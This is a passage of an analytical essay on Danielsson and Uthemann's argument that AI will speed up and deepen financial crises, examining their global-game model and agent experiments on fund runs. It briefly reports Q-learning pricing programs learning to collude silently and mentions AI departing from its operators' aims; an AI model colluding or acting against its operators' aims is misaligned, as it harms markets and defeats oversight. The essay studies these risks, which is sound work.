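# Danielsson and Uthemann's "Artificial intelligence and financial crises"

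## Why would AI make financial crises faster and more severe?

Jon Danielsson, director of the Systemic Risk Centre at the London School of Economics, and Andreas Uthemann, a principal researcher at the Bank of Canada, argue in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises* (2025) that the spread of AI through the financial industry will make crises faster and more severe. They mean systemic crises, in which institutions stop lending to one another and to the wider economy, and which can cost trillions of dollars. Most market disturbances are small, and they expect AI to cushion those, because a system that recognises a temporary dip can profit by buying into it. In a July 2024 column, *AI Financial Crises*, they predicted that AI would "lower volatility and fatten the tails", meaning that daily price swings would shrink while the extreme losses in the tails of the statistical distribution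 would grow. This makes the claim hard to test, because a quiet decade would fit both their view and the opposite view, that AI has made finance safer.

Danielsson and Uthemann developed the paper from earlier work with Robert Macrae, a colleague at the Systemic Risk Centre. In *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (2022), the three argued that AI suits routine risk management and compliance but performs badly in the rare events that threaten the whole system. Danielsson and Uthemann posted the first text of the crisis paper (the 2024 version) on the preprint server arXiv on 24 July 2024. It made a verbal argument without a formal model. They added a model in a revision of 31 May 2025 and posted the final text (the published version) on 7 July 2025, two weeks after the *Journal of Financial Stability* accepted it.

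Danielsson and Uthemann define AI as a "rational maximising agent", a term from Peter Norvig and Stuart Russell's textbook for a program that chooses whichever action best serves its goal. A conventional statistical model gives a number to a person, who then decides. An AI system of this kind learns from text as well as figures, and it can make the decision itself. It is uncertain how many banks let AI make decisions. In 2024, Danielsson and Uthemann cited a *Financial Times* report that only 6% of banks planned substantial use of AI, and noted that surveys disagreed. In his lecture slides *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Danielsson describes the treasury, the department that manages a bank's cash and funding, as already one of the largest users of AI in banks, though he gives no figures. The accuracy of that description matters because the treasury controls whether a bank keeps supplying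 money to others in a crisis.

### The one day in a thousand

Danielsson and Uthemann expect AI to amplify three old weaknesses, which they see behind almost every crisis since 1763, rather than create new causes of crises. The first is leverage, or investing with borrowed money, which leaves institutions vulnerable to small losses. For example, a bank with $100 of assets and $5 of its own capital is insolvent once the assets lose more than 5% of their value. The second is that institutions under stress rush into the safest and most liquid assets, leaving everyone else short of cash. The third is that the system is opaque, so in a panic nobody knows which of their trading partners is about to fail.

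Banks rush for liquid assets in a crisis because they follow a rule that Danielsson and Uthemann take from the economist A. D. Roy (1952), which is to maximise profit subject to not going bankrupt. On a normal day bankruptcy is remote, so banks focus on profit. On perhaps one day in a thousand, they put survival first. Danielsson explains the ratio in *The One-in-a-Thousand-Day Problem* (2024). A typical member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, suffers a systemic crisis once in 43 years, and the acute phase is short. One day in a thousand over 43 years, or about 15,700 days, comes to some sixteen days of panic per crisis. The ratio is a rule of thumb, and the argument depends on banks behaving differently on those days, not on the exact number. They convert what they can into central bank reserves and cancel credit lines, even at a heavy loss, and Danielsson attributes most of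 the economic damage of crises to this hoarding.

One bank's caution spreads through strategic complementarity, which means that one party's action makes others more inclined to do the same. When a bank sells bonds, their price falls, which weakens every other holder and gives each of them more reason to sell. Danielsson and Uthemann reduce a bank's options in a shock to two. It can run, by selling assets or withdrawing funds, or stay, by keeping or adding to its positions.

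| | A crisis follows | No crisis follows |
|---|---|---|
| **Run** | The bank gets out with limited losses | The bank has sold cheaply for no reason |
| **Stay** | The bank loses heavily and may fail | The bank profits as prices recover |

The right choice for each bank depends on what the other banks do, and they face the same table. Under the same conditions, every bank running and every bank staying can both be self-consistent outcomes. Economists call this multiple equilibria, and Danielsson and Uthemann later added their formal model to work out which outcome prevails.

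Suppose an AI system runs a bank's treasury and government bond prices fall sharply one morning. The system estimates the bank's losses and predicts what other bondholders are likely to do. If it classifies the fall as minor, the bank's survival isn't at risk, so it pursues profit. It keeps lending and buys bonds because, as Danielsson and Uthemann note, prices that drop below fundamental value in a crisis often recover quickly. Its purchases support the price. Systems at other banks detect the steadier price and buy too, and the disturbance passes, perhaps before a human committee would have met.

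Now suppose prices fall by the same amount on a morning when the system predicts a crisis. It sells bonds, calls in loans and withdraws funding from other institutions. Competing systems can't see its reasoning, but they detect the lower price and the missing funds, treat both as information, and do the same. Danielsson calls this stigmergic coordination, a term from biology for how ants coordinate through the trails they leave. Investors who borrowed against the bonds must then find more cash, so they sell too, and the crisis happens because enough systems acted on the forecast of one.

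The initial shock was the same on both mornings, and only the expectation about other banks differed. Larger shocks push more banks towards the second outcome because they bring more of them close to failure. But the verbal argument doesn't specify how large a shock is too large, so we can't tell from it how often AI would calm a market and how often it would wreck one.

### Why the first to leave loses least

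Running protects a bank only if it runs early. Suppose four banks each hold a block of the same stock, which trades at $100 a share, and each block sold lowers the price by $10. The first bank to sell gets $100 a share and the last gets $70. Each bank therefore has a reason to act before the others, even on weak evidence. Economists call this preemption.

Danielsson's example is Archegos Capital Management, an American firm that invested one family's fortune with a lot of borrowed money. In March 2021 it could not meet its margin calls, which are lenders' demands for more collateral. Its lenders were prime brokers, the divisions of large banks that finance and carry out trades for big investors, and they held the shares that Archegos had bet on. According to Danielsson's 2026 slides, Goldman Sachs and Deutsche Bank acted first and lost little. Credit Suisse lost $5.5 billion and Nomura $2.87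 billion. In his 2024 column, he writes that the two slower banks held lengthy meetings and hoped for the best.

Delay may not explain all of that gap. Sokolovski (2021), a finance professor writing in *Fortune* days after the collapse, suggested that Credit Suisse and Nomura might have accepted less collateral from the start because they were smaller players in a very competitive business. He also thought the failure of a single fund was very unlikely to endanger a large investment bank, let alone the financial system. The case is good evidence that exiting early limits losses, but because people made the decisions, it is not evidence that machines would respond more strongly to the same incentive.

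### Trust earned on the wrong days

In banking, wrong-way risk is an exposure that grows as the borrower nears default. Danielsson and Uthemann apply the term to reliance on AI, which they expect to be greatest where AI is least reliable.

The process starts with tasks that AI does well, such as fraud detection and the daily control of trading losses, which have clear objectives and many similar cases to learn from. Danielsson and colleagues argued in 2022 that good results there lead managers to hand over higher-level decisions as trust "creeps upon us", and that the saving on expensive human experts encourages them further. The longer a system runs, the harder it becomes to switch off, because the people around it no longer understand its internal model of the market.

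Financial markets generate terabytes of data daily, but almost all the data AI can learn from comes from normal days. Value-at-risk, the standard measure of market risk, typically concerns the worst day in a hundred, which is far too common to be informative about a crisis. The few crises on record differ from one another, and each changes how prices move afterwards because banks and regulators guard against the last danger. The most useful information, how each institution will react under extreme stress, is in no dataset, and Danielsson and Uthemann suspect that the institutions do not know it themselves.

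Danielsson and colleagues recount that DeepMind's AlphaZero mastered Go in under 48 hours by playing against itself. It could generate its own experience because the rules of Go are fixed and the opponent's only goal is to win. A treasury system has neither advantage, because its rivals' aims are partly hidden, new kinds of firms keep entering the market, and financial innovation adds new moves.

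Human bankers have little experience of crises either, and a language model has at least been trained on histories of past ones. Some of the 2022 argument is now dated. Danielsson and colleagues doubted then that a machine could work from an aim as loose as keeping the system safe, but people now give language models instructions of that kind every day. In his 2026 slides, Danielsson replies that AI has no inherent advantage even with all the literature and data, because crises start where no one is looking. That may be right, but it puts AI level with human judgement, not below it. For wrong-way risk to make crises worse than they already are, banks would also have to trust AI during a crisis more than they would have trusted a person with equally little experience. Danielsson and Uthemann's account of how trust in AI gradually grows makes this plausible, but they do not measure it.

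### When everyone sees the same risk

In a risk monoculture, many institutions see risk the same way because they share models, data or vendors. Few companies can afford the computing power, data and staff needed to build an advanced AI model, so Danielsson expects most financial institutions to end up running the same few. He thinks models with freely downloadable weights only partly solve this, since developers train them on much the same data. There are also few data vendors, and he names Bloomberg, LSEG and S&P. In a 2025 column that World Commerce Review reprinted as *AI and stability*, he wrote that three vendors were set to dominate AI financial analytics, each with almost a monopoly in its area.

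Institutions that view risk the same way buy together in a boom and sell together when prices fall. When all of them sell, nobody is left to buy, and the price drops further than the news warrants. Danielsson and Uthemann add that banks hold back from running partly because they don't know whether others will run. A bank that knows its competitors use the same model can guess their next move from its own, which weakens that restraint.

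The statistics of averages make the danger precise. Suppose that *n* institutions each misjudge a risk by a random error with variance σ², and that any two of these errors have correlation ρ. The variance of the average error is then

σ² [ρ + (1 − ρ)/n].

If the errors are independent (ρ = 0), a hundred institutions together cut the variance to a hundredth of its original size, but if ρ is 0.5, the variance never falls below half, however many institutions there are. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, by the Federal Reserve economists Nagaraj and Lee (2026), derives a floor of this kind for populations of AI agents that share one foundation model, the large general-purpose model on which firms build their own applications. Careful checking at each bank does not remove the floor, because the risk is a property of the whole population of agents.

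The size of ρ in practice is an empirical question. Two banks can license the same model and still give it different instructions, private data and starting positions. Banks can also converge without sharing a supplier. Danielsson and colleagues expected in 2022 that AI would find the best-performing methods so dependably that firms would settle on the same few, all vulnerable to the same surprise. Regulation had this effect before AI did. Danielsson writes that when every bank follows the same official instructions for measuring risk, prudent banks sell together into a falling market and make the fall worse.

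He also holds that a monoculture makes convergence on a crisis more likely, since the same models interpret the same signals in the same way. But this reason shows only that institutions are more likely to make the same choice, which could be to stay. Whether they would run depends on how these systems choose under stress, which researchers have since begun to test in experiments.

### Minutes instead of weeks

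Danielsson and Uthemann expect that with AI, financial stress that once took days or weeks to unfold will take minutes or hours. In the 2026 slides, Danielsson describes trading agents reacting to news within milliseconds or seconds. Withdrawals of funding follow within minutes or hours, and margin calls and strains at clearing houses, which stand between buyers and sellers, within hours or days. Help from the authorities takes days to weeks. In past crises, officials used that time to telephone bankers and organise rescues. Danielsson and Uthemann warn that an AI system may already have sold everything by the time the chair of the Federal Reserve calls.

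Speed can make a crisis more severe as well as shorter. Larger effects on prices and shorter reaction times leave less time for new buyers to arrive or for anyone to find out whether a rumour is true, so a bank that might have survived a slow decline fails in a quick one. Speed also encourages preemption. When competitors can leave within seconds, waiting for better evidence is riskier, so institutions have reason to act on weaker signals. Doing so catches more real crises but produces more false alarms, and if many systems do it together, a false alarm can start a real run. In calm conditions, speed also helps, because fast buyers halt a dip sooner. Danielsson and Uthemann accept this, and note that the ability to react faster does not mean that AI will do so.

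Danielsson and Uthemann changed their list of dangers between the 2024 version and the published one. The 2024 version named four channels, which they had already used in a 2023 working paper and had derived from general research on the risks of AI to society. These were misinformation (users depend on AI without understanding its limits), malicious use (well-funded actors pursue profit with little concern for the social cost), misalignment (AI departs from its operators' aims) and oligopoly (a few suppliers dominate). The published version lists malicious use, wrong-way risk, synchronisation and speed. Wrong-way risk covers most of what was under misinformation, and synchronisation covers the effect of oligopoly on behaviour. Speed, which ran through the whole 2024 text, now has its own heading, while misalignment is no longer on the list. The new headings describe how a crisis unfolds,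 which makes them easier to connect to a model of bank runs.

Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2025) similarly list concentration, uniform models, excessive trust and speed, and add the difficulty of monitoring AI. Their agreement shows that the concern is common among specialists in financial stability, but it is not separate evidence that the mechanisms work as described.

### What earlier automated crashes show

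Danielsson and Uthemann draw on three episodes in which automation upset markets. In the 1980s, many funds used portfolio insurance, a set of rules meant to limit losses by selling as prices fell. The selling lowered prices further, which triggered more selling. On 19 October 1987, the US stock market lost about 23% of its value, roughly $600 billion, in a day. Yet Danielsson and colleagues write that the crash had "practically no impact on the real economy".

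They contrast that crash with the 2008 crisis. Even if half of all subprime mortgage borrowers had defaulted and lenders had recovered only half of the money, the loss would have been less than $300 billion. The threat of that loss nearly brought down the financial system because it exposed links between institutions that nobody had known about. This comparison is in some tension with the later paper, because the fast, automated crash did little lasting harm, while the far more damaging crisis built up over many months, at human speed, from leverage and opacity. Automated selling seems to become dangerous only when combined with those older weaknesses, which is what Danielsson and Uthemann say of AI. A sudden fall in prices is therefore weak evidence of a systemic crisis.

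The August 2007 episode, which the 2024 version places in June, is closer to a monoculture. Quantitative hedge funds, which trade on statistical patterns, had independently adopted similar strategies without needing a common supplier. When some of them began to sell, the prices of the shares they held in common moved against the rest, which then sold too. Their losses were severe, but the global crisis that followed stemmed from mortgages and bank funding. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, US share indices plunged within minutes as automated traders sold or withdrew from the market, then regained most of the loss the same afternoon.

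All three episodes involved algorithms much simpler than today's AI, and none became a systemic crisis by itself. Finance has also used fast machines for decades, above all in high-frequency trading, where programs buy and sell within fractions of a second. Danielsson and Uthemann argue that AI differs from these programs, which perform a narrow task. An AI system pursues a goal, learns from text as well as prices, and can take decisions that used to belong to senior staff. It also observes its competitors and adjusts to them, so the systems eventually train one another. This difference would matter most in the treasury, because a treasury system that stops lending cuts off other banks and companies from the cash they need to pay their debts, while a trading program that stops leaves a gap in one market for an afternoon.

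The same flexibility could prevent a crash. Portfolio insurance programs sold in 1987 because their rules required it, but an AI system that can assess why prices are falling may buy instead. Danielsson and Uthemann acknowledge that if such systems give less weight to survival and converge on recovery, they will absorb the shock and no crisis will follow.

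## What does the formal model prove?

Danielsson and Uthemann use a global game to work out whether "all run" or "all stay" will prevail. This is a coordination model in which each player sees a slightly different, noisy signal of the true state and must guess what the others will do. The model supports their claims that AI makes runs more complete and that surer exits make the financial system more fragile. It does not show that crises will unfold faster, and its result on shared information depends on assumptions about data quality, which they do not measure.

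### The game

The players are a very large number of investors. A share µ of them are AI systems and the rest are people. All investors decide simultaneously, and only once, whether to run or stay. A crisis occurs if the share of investors who run, *a*, reaches θ, the strength of the system. At θ = 0.4, for example, the system survives a run by 30% of investors but not one by 50%.

| | Crisis | No crisis |
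|---|---|---|
| **Run** | 0 | 0 |
| **Stay** | −c | b − c |

The cost of staying, such as the interest on a borrowed position, is *c*, and *b* is the larger gain an investor collects if no crisis comes. Staying is worthwhile if the probability of no crisis is at least *c/b*. An investor with *b* = 10 and *c* = 5 needs to be at least 50% sure that no crisis will come.

If everyone knew θ exactly, "all run" and "all stay" would both be equilibria at any value between 0 and 1. There would be only one equilibrium outside that range, because the system fails when θ is below 0 even if nobody runs, and survives when θ is above 1 even if everybody does.

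Morris and Shin (1998), in *Unique Equilibrium in a Model of Self-Fulfilling Currency Attacks*, showed that a little noise can remove the ambiguity. Suppose each investor sees only a private signal, x = θ + ση, where η is a random error and σ sets its size. An investor whose signal is so bad that θ must be below 0 will run whatever the others do. An investor with a slightly better signal knows that many others may have seen signals that bad, so it runs too, and the same reasoning extends to progressively better signals. Similar reasoning works downwards from investors who are certain that the system cannot fail. The two chains of reasoning meet at one cut-off signal, below which investors run and above which they stay.

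### Where the crisis threshold comes from

The crisis threshold θ*, the strength below which a run succeeds, can be found by considering the marginal investor, whose signal falls exactly on the cut-off. Everyone with a worse signal runs, so the share of investors who run, *a*, is the share with worse signals than the marginal investor's. That investor can infer something about θ from the signal, but nothing about how the signal ranks against others. The investor therefore regards every value of *a* between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Morris and Shin (2000), in *Global Games*, call this belief Laplacian, after Laplace's advice to treat unknown events as equally probable.

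Fewer investors run when the system is stronger, and exactly at the threshold the share who run equals θ*. There is no crisis, then, whenever *a* is below θ*. For a number that is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, the probability of that is θ* itself. The marginal investor is indifferent between running and staying, so the expected payoff from staying must be zero:

b θ* − c = 0, which gives θ* = c/b.

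With b = 10 and c = 5, the threshold is 0.5. A system of strength θ = 0.55 survives, but one of strength 0.45 collapses, even though it would have survived if fewer than 45% of investors had run. The frequency of crises also depends on how often θ falls below the threshold, so a threshold of 0.5 does not mean that they happen half the time. Danielsson and Uthemann assume only that θ is equally likely to lie anywhere within some range.

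### Sharper private signals

Danielsson and Uthemann expect AI to process information better than people do, which in the model means a smaller σ. Sharper signals change how many investors misjudge the situation, but they don't change the likelihood of a crisis, because σ does not appear in θ* = c/b. If the errors are spread evenly over their range and the threshold is 0.5, the shares of investors who run are as follows.

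| | Noisy signals (σ = 0.4) | Sharp signals (σ = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| **θ = 0.55, no crisis** | 37.5% run | Nobody runs |
| **θ = 0.45, crisis** | 62.5% run | Everybody runs |

Needless selling disappears when the system is sound, and runs become complete when it isn't. This result is the closest the model comes to the prediction that AI will calm ordinary markets and worsen extreme ones. The result also holds if only the AI investors have better information. Sákovics and Steiner's *Who Matters in Coordination Problems?* (2012), whose set-up the paper adapts, found that a better-informed group has no extra influence on the outcome.

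The mechanism, however, fits poorly with the argument about wrong-way risk. Danielsson and Uthemann concede in a footnote that AI's advantage in prediction may not extend to unprecedented crises. If AI is least reliable in those crises, σ is large when they occur, and runs would be no more complete than they are among people.

The fixed threshold also results from the simple payoffs, which vary with θ only through the crisis itself. Other set-ups give different results. For example, Heinemann and Illing's *Speculative attacks* (2002) models currency attacks and finds that more transparent government policy makes an attack less likely.

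### Shared signals

Next, Danielsson and Uthemann add a public signal, y = θ + σp u, which all investors see. The error *u* is the same for everyone, and σp sets its size. Danielsson and Uthemann expect public information to weigh more heavily in AI decisions than in people's, because AI systems share models and data.

A public signal affects behaviour both as evidence about θ and as evidence about what everyone else now believes. Morris and Shin use this to explain why markets react strongly to central bankers who state the obvious. If the public news is worse than the marginal investor's own signal, most other investors have probably seen worse signals than it has, so it expects more than half of them to run.

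When public signals are precise enough, multiple equilibria return. The paper relies here on Hellwig (2002), in *Public information, private information, and the multiplicity of equilibria in coordination games*, and does not give a formula. The textbook condition assumes that errors follow the normal distribution, or bell curve. There is then a single equilibrium for every possible public signal if and only if

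σ/σp² ≤ √(2π) ≈ 2.51.

Angeletos and Werning (2006), in *Crises and Prices*, state the same condition in their own notation and credit it to Morris and Shin. For c/b = 0.5 it is easy to see where it comes from. The threshold must then satisfy

Φ⁻¹(θ*) = (σ/σp²)(θ* − y),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. Plotted against θ*, the left side is a curve whose slope is never below √(2π), and the right side is a straight line with slope σ/σp². If the line is no steeper than the flattest part of the curve, the two cross only once. A steeper line can cross the curve three times.

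Suppose the public signal is y = 0.5 and σp = 0.5. If σ = 1, the ratio is 4 and the equation has three solutions for the threshold, at about 0.03, 0.50 and 0.97. The same news is therefore consistent with both a calm market, where only a system close to collapse fails, and a panicky one, where almost any system fails. If private noise falls to σ = 0.5, the ratio is 2 and only the threshold of 0.50 remains.

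The two informational effects of AI therefore work in opposite directions. Precise public signals help investors to coordinate, while precise private signals lead them to rely on their own evidence, which makes their actions harder for others to predict. A proportional change in public noise affects the condition more than the same change in private noise, because public noise enters it squared.

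| Private noise σ | Public noise σp | σ/σp² | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 4 | Multiple for some public signals |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | One |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 4 | Multiple for some public signals |

Between the second row and the third, both kinds of signal improve by the same proportion, and multiple equilibria come back. To prevent this, private noise would have to shrink with the square of public noise. Danielsson and Uthemann assume that AI raises the ratio σ/σp. If public signals also become more precise, σ/σp² must rise as well, so their conclusion does follow from the assumption. But they don't estimate either quantity for real institutions. This is an old difficulty with global games. In their lecture slides *Common Belief Foundations of Global Games*, Morris and Shin (2007) listed among the criticisms of their approach that we may not know what these noisy signals are in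 real life.

A small change in public news can have a large effect even when there is only one equilibrium. With σ and σp both at 0.5, a fall in the public signal from 0.50 to 0.45 raises the threshold from 0.50 to about 0.67. This gives some support to Danielsson and Uthemann's claim that a little coordinated misinformation could set off a run. But investors in the model know how reliable the public signal is, and they would discount it if they expected forgeries.

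### Bounded noise and market prices

The normal-noise condition is only an illustration, since the paper uses bounded noise. Its error terms lie between −1/2 and 1/2 and are multiplied by σp, so σp is the full width of the range of possible errors, not a standard deviation. If σp = 0.5 and the public signal is 0.5, everyone knows that θ lies between 0.25 and 0.75. No investor in that range would run, or stay, regardless of what the others do, so the reasoning that produced a single cut-off can't start. "All run" and "all stay" are both equilibria, however sharp the private signals are.

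Under the paper's assumptions, then, better private information does not help restore a single outcome after news of this kind. That makes multiple equilibria easier to obtain than Danielsson and Uthemann suggest, but it also weakens the link with AI, because any public signal accurate enough to rule out both extremes would have the same effect in a market with only human traders.

There is a better reason to doubt that private information will keep markets stable, and Danielsson and Uthemann do not use it. Angeletos and Werning point out that public information in a crisis comes largely from prices, and that prices depend on what traders privately know. In their model, investors first trade an asset using their private signals, then see its price, and only then decide whether to join an attack. Traders with sharper signals respond more strongly to them, so the price becomes a more accurate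 guide to θ. The noise in the price is

σp = γ σε σ²,

where γ is the traders' aversion to risk and σε is the size of random shifts in the supply of the asset. Putting this into the condition above gives a ratio of 1/(γ²σε²σ³). With a fixed public signal, halving private noise would halve the ratio. Once prices carry the information, halving private noise multiplies the ratio by eight. Better private information therefore produces multiple equilibria, where earlier it had removed them.

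The strength of this effect depends on the market. Angeletos and Werning find that if the asset's payoff also contains noise unrelated to θ, the price can become only so informative, and there is again a single equilibrium once private signals are very precise. If the payoff depends on whether the attack succeeds, as the value of bank shares depends on whether there is a run, multiple equilibria remain. They also remain when investors watch one another's actions directly instead of a price, which is close to the stigmergic coordination Danielsson describes.

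Disagreement about what the news means may give people some protection. *Speculative Attacks with Multiple Sources of Public Information* examines investors who receive several public signals, and finds that there is a single equilibrium only if the signals are sufficiently dispersed and the investors differ enough over which ones to trust. Banks that run the same model on the same news feeds would differ less. This setup captures the worry about risk monoculture more exactly than Danielsson and Uthemann's single public signal does, because it separates having the same data from interpreting it in the same way.

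### Surer exits

To represent speed, Danielsson and Uthemann assume that an AI investor that tries to run always gets out, while a person succeeds only with probability *p*. A person who fails receives the same payoff as one who stayed. The threshold becomes

θ* = (c/b)[(1 − µ)p + µ].

With c/b = 0.5 and p = 0.6, it rises with the share of AI investors:

| AI share µ | Crisis threshold θ* |
|---|---|
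| 0 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.50 |

A system of strength 0.35 would survive in a market of people and collapse in one that is half AI.

The formula follows from counting only successful withdrawals. If every investor tries to run, all the AI investors and a fraction *p* of the people withdraw successfully, so total withdrawals are W = (1 − µ)p + µ. The marginal investor still considers every share of attempted runs equally likely, so successful withdrawals are equally likely to be anything from 0 to W. The probability that they stay below θ* is θ*/W.

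The risk of failing to get out does not change what a person must believe to stay. A failed run gives the same payoff as staying, so the choice depends only on the cases where a run succeeds, and the payoffs in those cases are the same as before. Both people and AI investors stay if the probability of no crisis is at least c/b. Setting θ*/W equal to c/b gives the formula.

Sákovics and Steiner reach the same result in an example about bank deposits. They had in mind partial freezes such as Argentina's in 2001–2002, when courts could let some depositors withdraw. In their example, a regulator chooses the probability that a withdrawal by each group succeeds, and the threshold is the sum over groups of

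(group's share) × (probability of success) × c/b.

Using *p* for people and 1 for AI gives the speed formula exactly. The proof relies on the "belief constraint". Under this constraint, different groups may hold different beliefs about how many others will act, but the weighted average of the marginal investors' beliefs is always uniform. The formula therefore still holds if AI investors have more precise signals than people.

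Danielsson and Uthemann leave out this step in their appendix. They derive the threshold for groups with different costs and gains, then assert that Sákovics and Steiner's analysis "implies" the speed formula. The omission matters because their main text defines *a* as the mass of investors who *decide* to run. If attempts alone could cause a crisis, the threshold would be c/b whatever the share of AI, and speed would have no effect. The result is correct only if failed withdrawals do no damage to the system.

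The result is also narrower than the talk of speed suggests. The threshold with AI alone, c/b, is the same as in the basic model, where investors can always withdraw. AI raises the threshold to that level but no further, by removing the protection that slow human investors provided by acting like a partial deposit freeze. How much protection is lost depends on *p*. If people already manage to withdraw 95% of the time (*p* = 0.95), perhaps because they can move deposits by phone, replacing all of them with AI raises the threshold only from 0.475 to 0.50.

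The threshold rises because a run by AI investors takes more money out, which gives every other investor more reason to run. Danielsson and Uthemann instead attribute the rise to preemption, where people fear that AI will act before them, but nobody in this game can act before anyone else.

### What the model leaves out

The game is played once and doesn't model the passage of time, so it doesn't prove that a crisis would take "minutes instead of days". Danielsson and Uthemann argue for that claim in words, using comparisons with flash crashes and with other economists' models of how bubbles burst. A dynamic model would have to specify how quickly news arrives, how long an order takes to execute and when new buyers appear.

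The model doesn't prove that AI makes crises more severe, either. A crisis in the model either happens or doesn't, and an investor who stays through one loses *c* regardless of how many others run. The closest measure of severity is the volume of withdrawals in a full run, which in the example above rises from 0.6 with people alone to 1 with AI alone. But the model doesn't include asset prices, which those withdrawals could depress, or lending to the wider economy, which they could cut off.

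The model also omits leverage, although Danielsson and Uthemann say that AI amplifies it. Financing costs can raise *c*, and therefore the threshold, but AI has no effect on *c*. Investors maximise the same expected payoff whether the system is strong or weak. They never switch from seeking profit to seeking survival, whereas banks under Roy's rule do so on one day in a thousand.

The model represents AI only as better private signals, more weight on shared signals and more certain execution. Any technology with those properties, such as electronic trading or a faster payment system, would give the same results. This makes the conclusions more general, but we cannot use the model to determine whether AI systems will choose differently from people with the same information.

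The assumption to examine is the marginal investor's belief about how many others will run. Morris and Shin stress that players can reach the equilibrium without elaborate reasoning if each treats every share of others acting as equally likely and chooses the best response. An AI system trained on histories of panics might start by expecting more investors to run. With c/b = 0.5, an AI that expected at least half of all investors to run, and thought every share above half equally likely, would run whenever the financial system's strength was below 0.75.

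## Do AI investors run together when tested?

Researchers have no real run by AI investors to study, so they place AI agents in simplified games and count how many withdraw. Danielsson and Uthemann cite a pricing experiment by Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), in which Q-learning programs set prices in a simulated market with few sellers. Q-learning is a simple form of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which action brings the highest reward. The programs learned to charge more than competing firms would, although they could not communicate and nobody had told them to collude. When one cut its price, its rival also cut prices for a while, and then both gradually raised them again.

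Collusion on prices differs from a joint run in two ways. Colluding sellers need the threat of punishment, because each could gain by undercutting the others. A run needs no such threat, because each investor does best by leaving once everyone else is leaving. Colluding sellers also profit from coordinating, whereas investors who all run can end up worse off than if they had all stayed. Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, call the first outcome "win-win" and the second "lose-lose". Investors who could collude in this sense would all stay. The pricing experiment shows that algorithms can coordinate silently, but it gives no reason to expect them to coordinate on a run.

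### A fund that investors can leave

Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues tested runs directly in *Ex Machina*, the European Central Bank working paper behind that summary. They cite the published version of Danielsson and Uthemann's paper and present their experiment as a test of how AI behaves in this kind of coordination game.

Their game has 50 investors in a mutual fund. Thirty of them choose whether to redeem their shares (run) or stay, and the other 20 always stay. An investor who redeems receives 1. To raise that money the fund must sell assets worth 1.25, because it sells at a discount, and the investors who stay bear the loss. If W other investors redeem, staying pays

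2θ × (50 − 1.25W)/(50 − W),

where θ, between 0 and 1, is the strength of the fund's investments. At θ = 0.6, staying pays 1.20 if nobody else redeems, exactly 1 if 20 others do, and 0.79 if all 29 do. Below θ = 0.5, redeeming is the better choice whatever the others do, and above about 0.77 staying is. In between, "all run" and "all stay" are both equilibria.

Anand and colleagues ran the game with two kinds of AI. The Q-learning agents did not know the payoff formula and learned by playing 500,000 rounds in each of 25 separate training runs. The LLM agents all ran on the same large language model, DeepSeek's R1. Each made one choice after receiving the same written description of the game in a separate call to the model, with the randomness setting at zero.

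In the simplest version, everyone knows θ. The Q-learning agents all redeemed when θ was below about 0.56 and all stayed when it was above. An investor who assumed that each of the others was tossing a coin would act the same way. With these numbers, the global-game formula in *Ex Machina* gives a threshold of about 0.57. Danielsson and Uthemann's assumption about what the marginal investor expects of others therefore works well for this kind of AI, at least as long as the fund cannot default.

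### The hot stove effect

Anand and colleagues then added default risk. The fund earned its full return with probability θ and otherwise paid nothing to those who had stayed. The average payoff was the same as before, so an investor who cares only about the average should not change its behaviour. But the Q-learning agents changed theirs a great deal. They redeemed at values of θ up to about 0.85, which is well into the range where staying is better whatever the others do.

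The cause lies in how they learn. After each round, an agent updates the value it attaches to the action it has just taken:

new value = 0.9 × old value + 0.1 × latest payoff.

Suppose θ = 0.8 and nobody else redeems. Staying pays 2 in eight rounds out of ten and nothing in the other two, an average of 1.6. Redeeming always pays 1. Each default cuts the agent's estimate of the value of staying by a tenth, so five defaults in a row lower it from 1.6 to 0.94, and the agent switches to redeeming. The chance of five straight defaults is only about one in 3,000, but training is long enough for it to happen. Once the agent redeems, it learns what staying would have paid only through random experiments, which become rarer as training goes on. Its departure also lowers the payoff of those who remain, which pushes them towards redeeming too.

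This is the "hot stove effect", named after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that sits on a hot stove lid will never sit on a cold one either. Smaller losses weaken the effect. When investors recovered 0.75 in a default, with the average return unchanged, the switching point fell by about 0.2 and the agents no longer redeemed where staying was clearly better. Slower learning only delayed the problem. When the fund could also run out of cash, the switching point rose to about 0.95.

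The result supports Danielsson and Uthemann's fear that AI systems can converge on a run that harms all of them. But these agents run because of their own past losses, whereas the AI in Danielsson and Uthemann's paper runs because it correctly predicts what others will do. The agents also learned from thousands of defaults, while a bank's system would have almost no crises to learn from. A trial-and-error learner trained on calm years might well have the opposite bias and stay invested too long.

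### Language models that disagree

All the LLM agents redeemed when θ was below 0.5, and all stayed when it was above 0.77. Their written reasoning contained the correct tipping points, such as 20 redemptions at θ = 0.6. They hardly reacted to default risk, because they compared average payoffs.

In the middle range of θ, the agents split, and fewer redeemed as θ rose. At θ = 0.55, some stayed because they expected everyone to settle on the outcome that was best for the group. Others redeemed because they expected the rest to play safe, gave both actions equal odds, or prepared for the worst. Each line of reasoning was consistent, and the instructions didn't favour any of them.

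The agents all reasoned the same way once they received private signals, so that each saw θ with a random error instead of θ itself. All thirty expected the others to redeem below some cut-off signal, as in a global game. With θ at 0.55 and errors of up to 0.05 in either direction, 16 redeemed and 14 stayed because their signals differed. When the errors were no larger than 0.01, the whole group switched between staying and redeeming almost at once around the threshold. This supports the model's prediction that more precise private information makes runs more complete.

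The version without private signals gives less support to Danielsson and Uthemann. They expect shared information to make AI investors act alike, but when every LLM agent saw the same θ, usually only some of them ran if θ was in the middle range. Such partial runs make the market hard to predict, which is a different danger from everyone leaving at once.

The agents may have matched the theory so closely partly because of their training and instructions. Some recognised the game with private signals as a global game, a standard subject in the economics texts on which such models train, and their instructions spelled out how the errors in the signals were distributed. Investors in a crisis receive no such description, and Anand and colleagues expect more disagreement without it. They did test different wordings of the game without signals. A wording that never mentioned funds or money produced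 fewer redemptions, though the agents still disagreed. Anand and colleagues suspect that mentioning money triggers a caution the model acquired in training.

### Following the crowd

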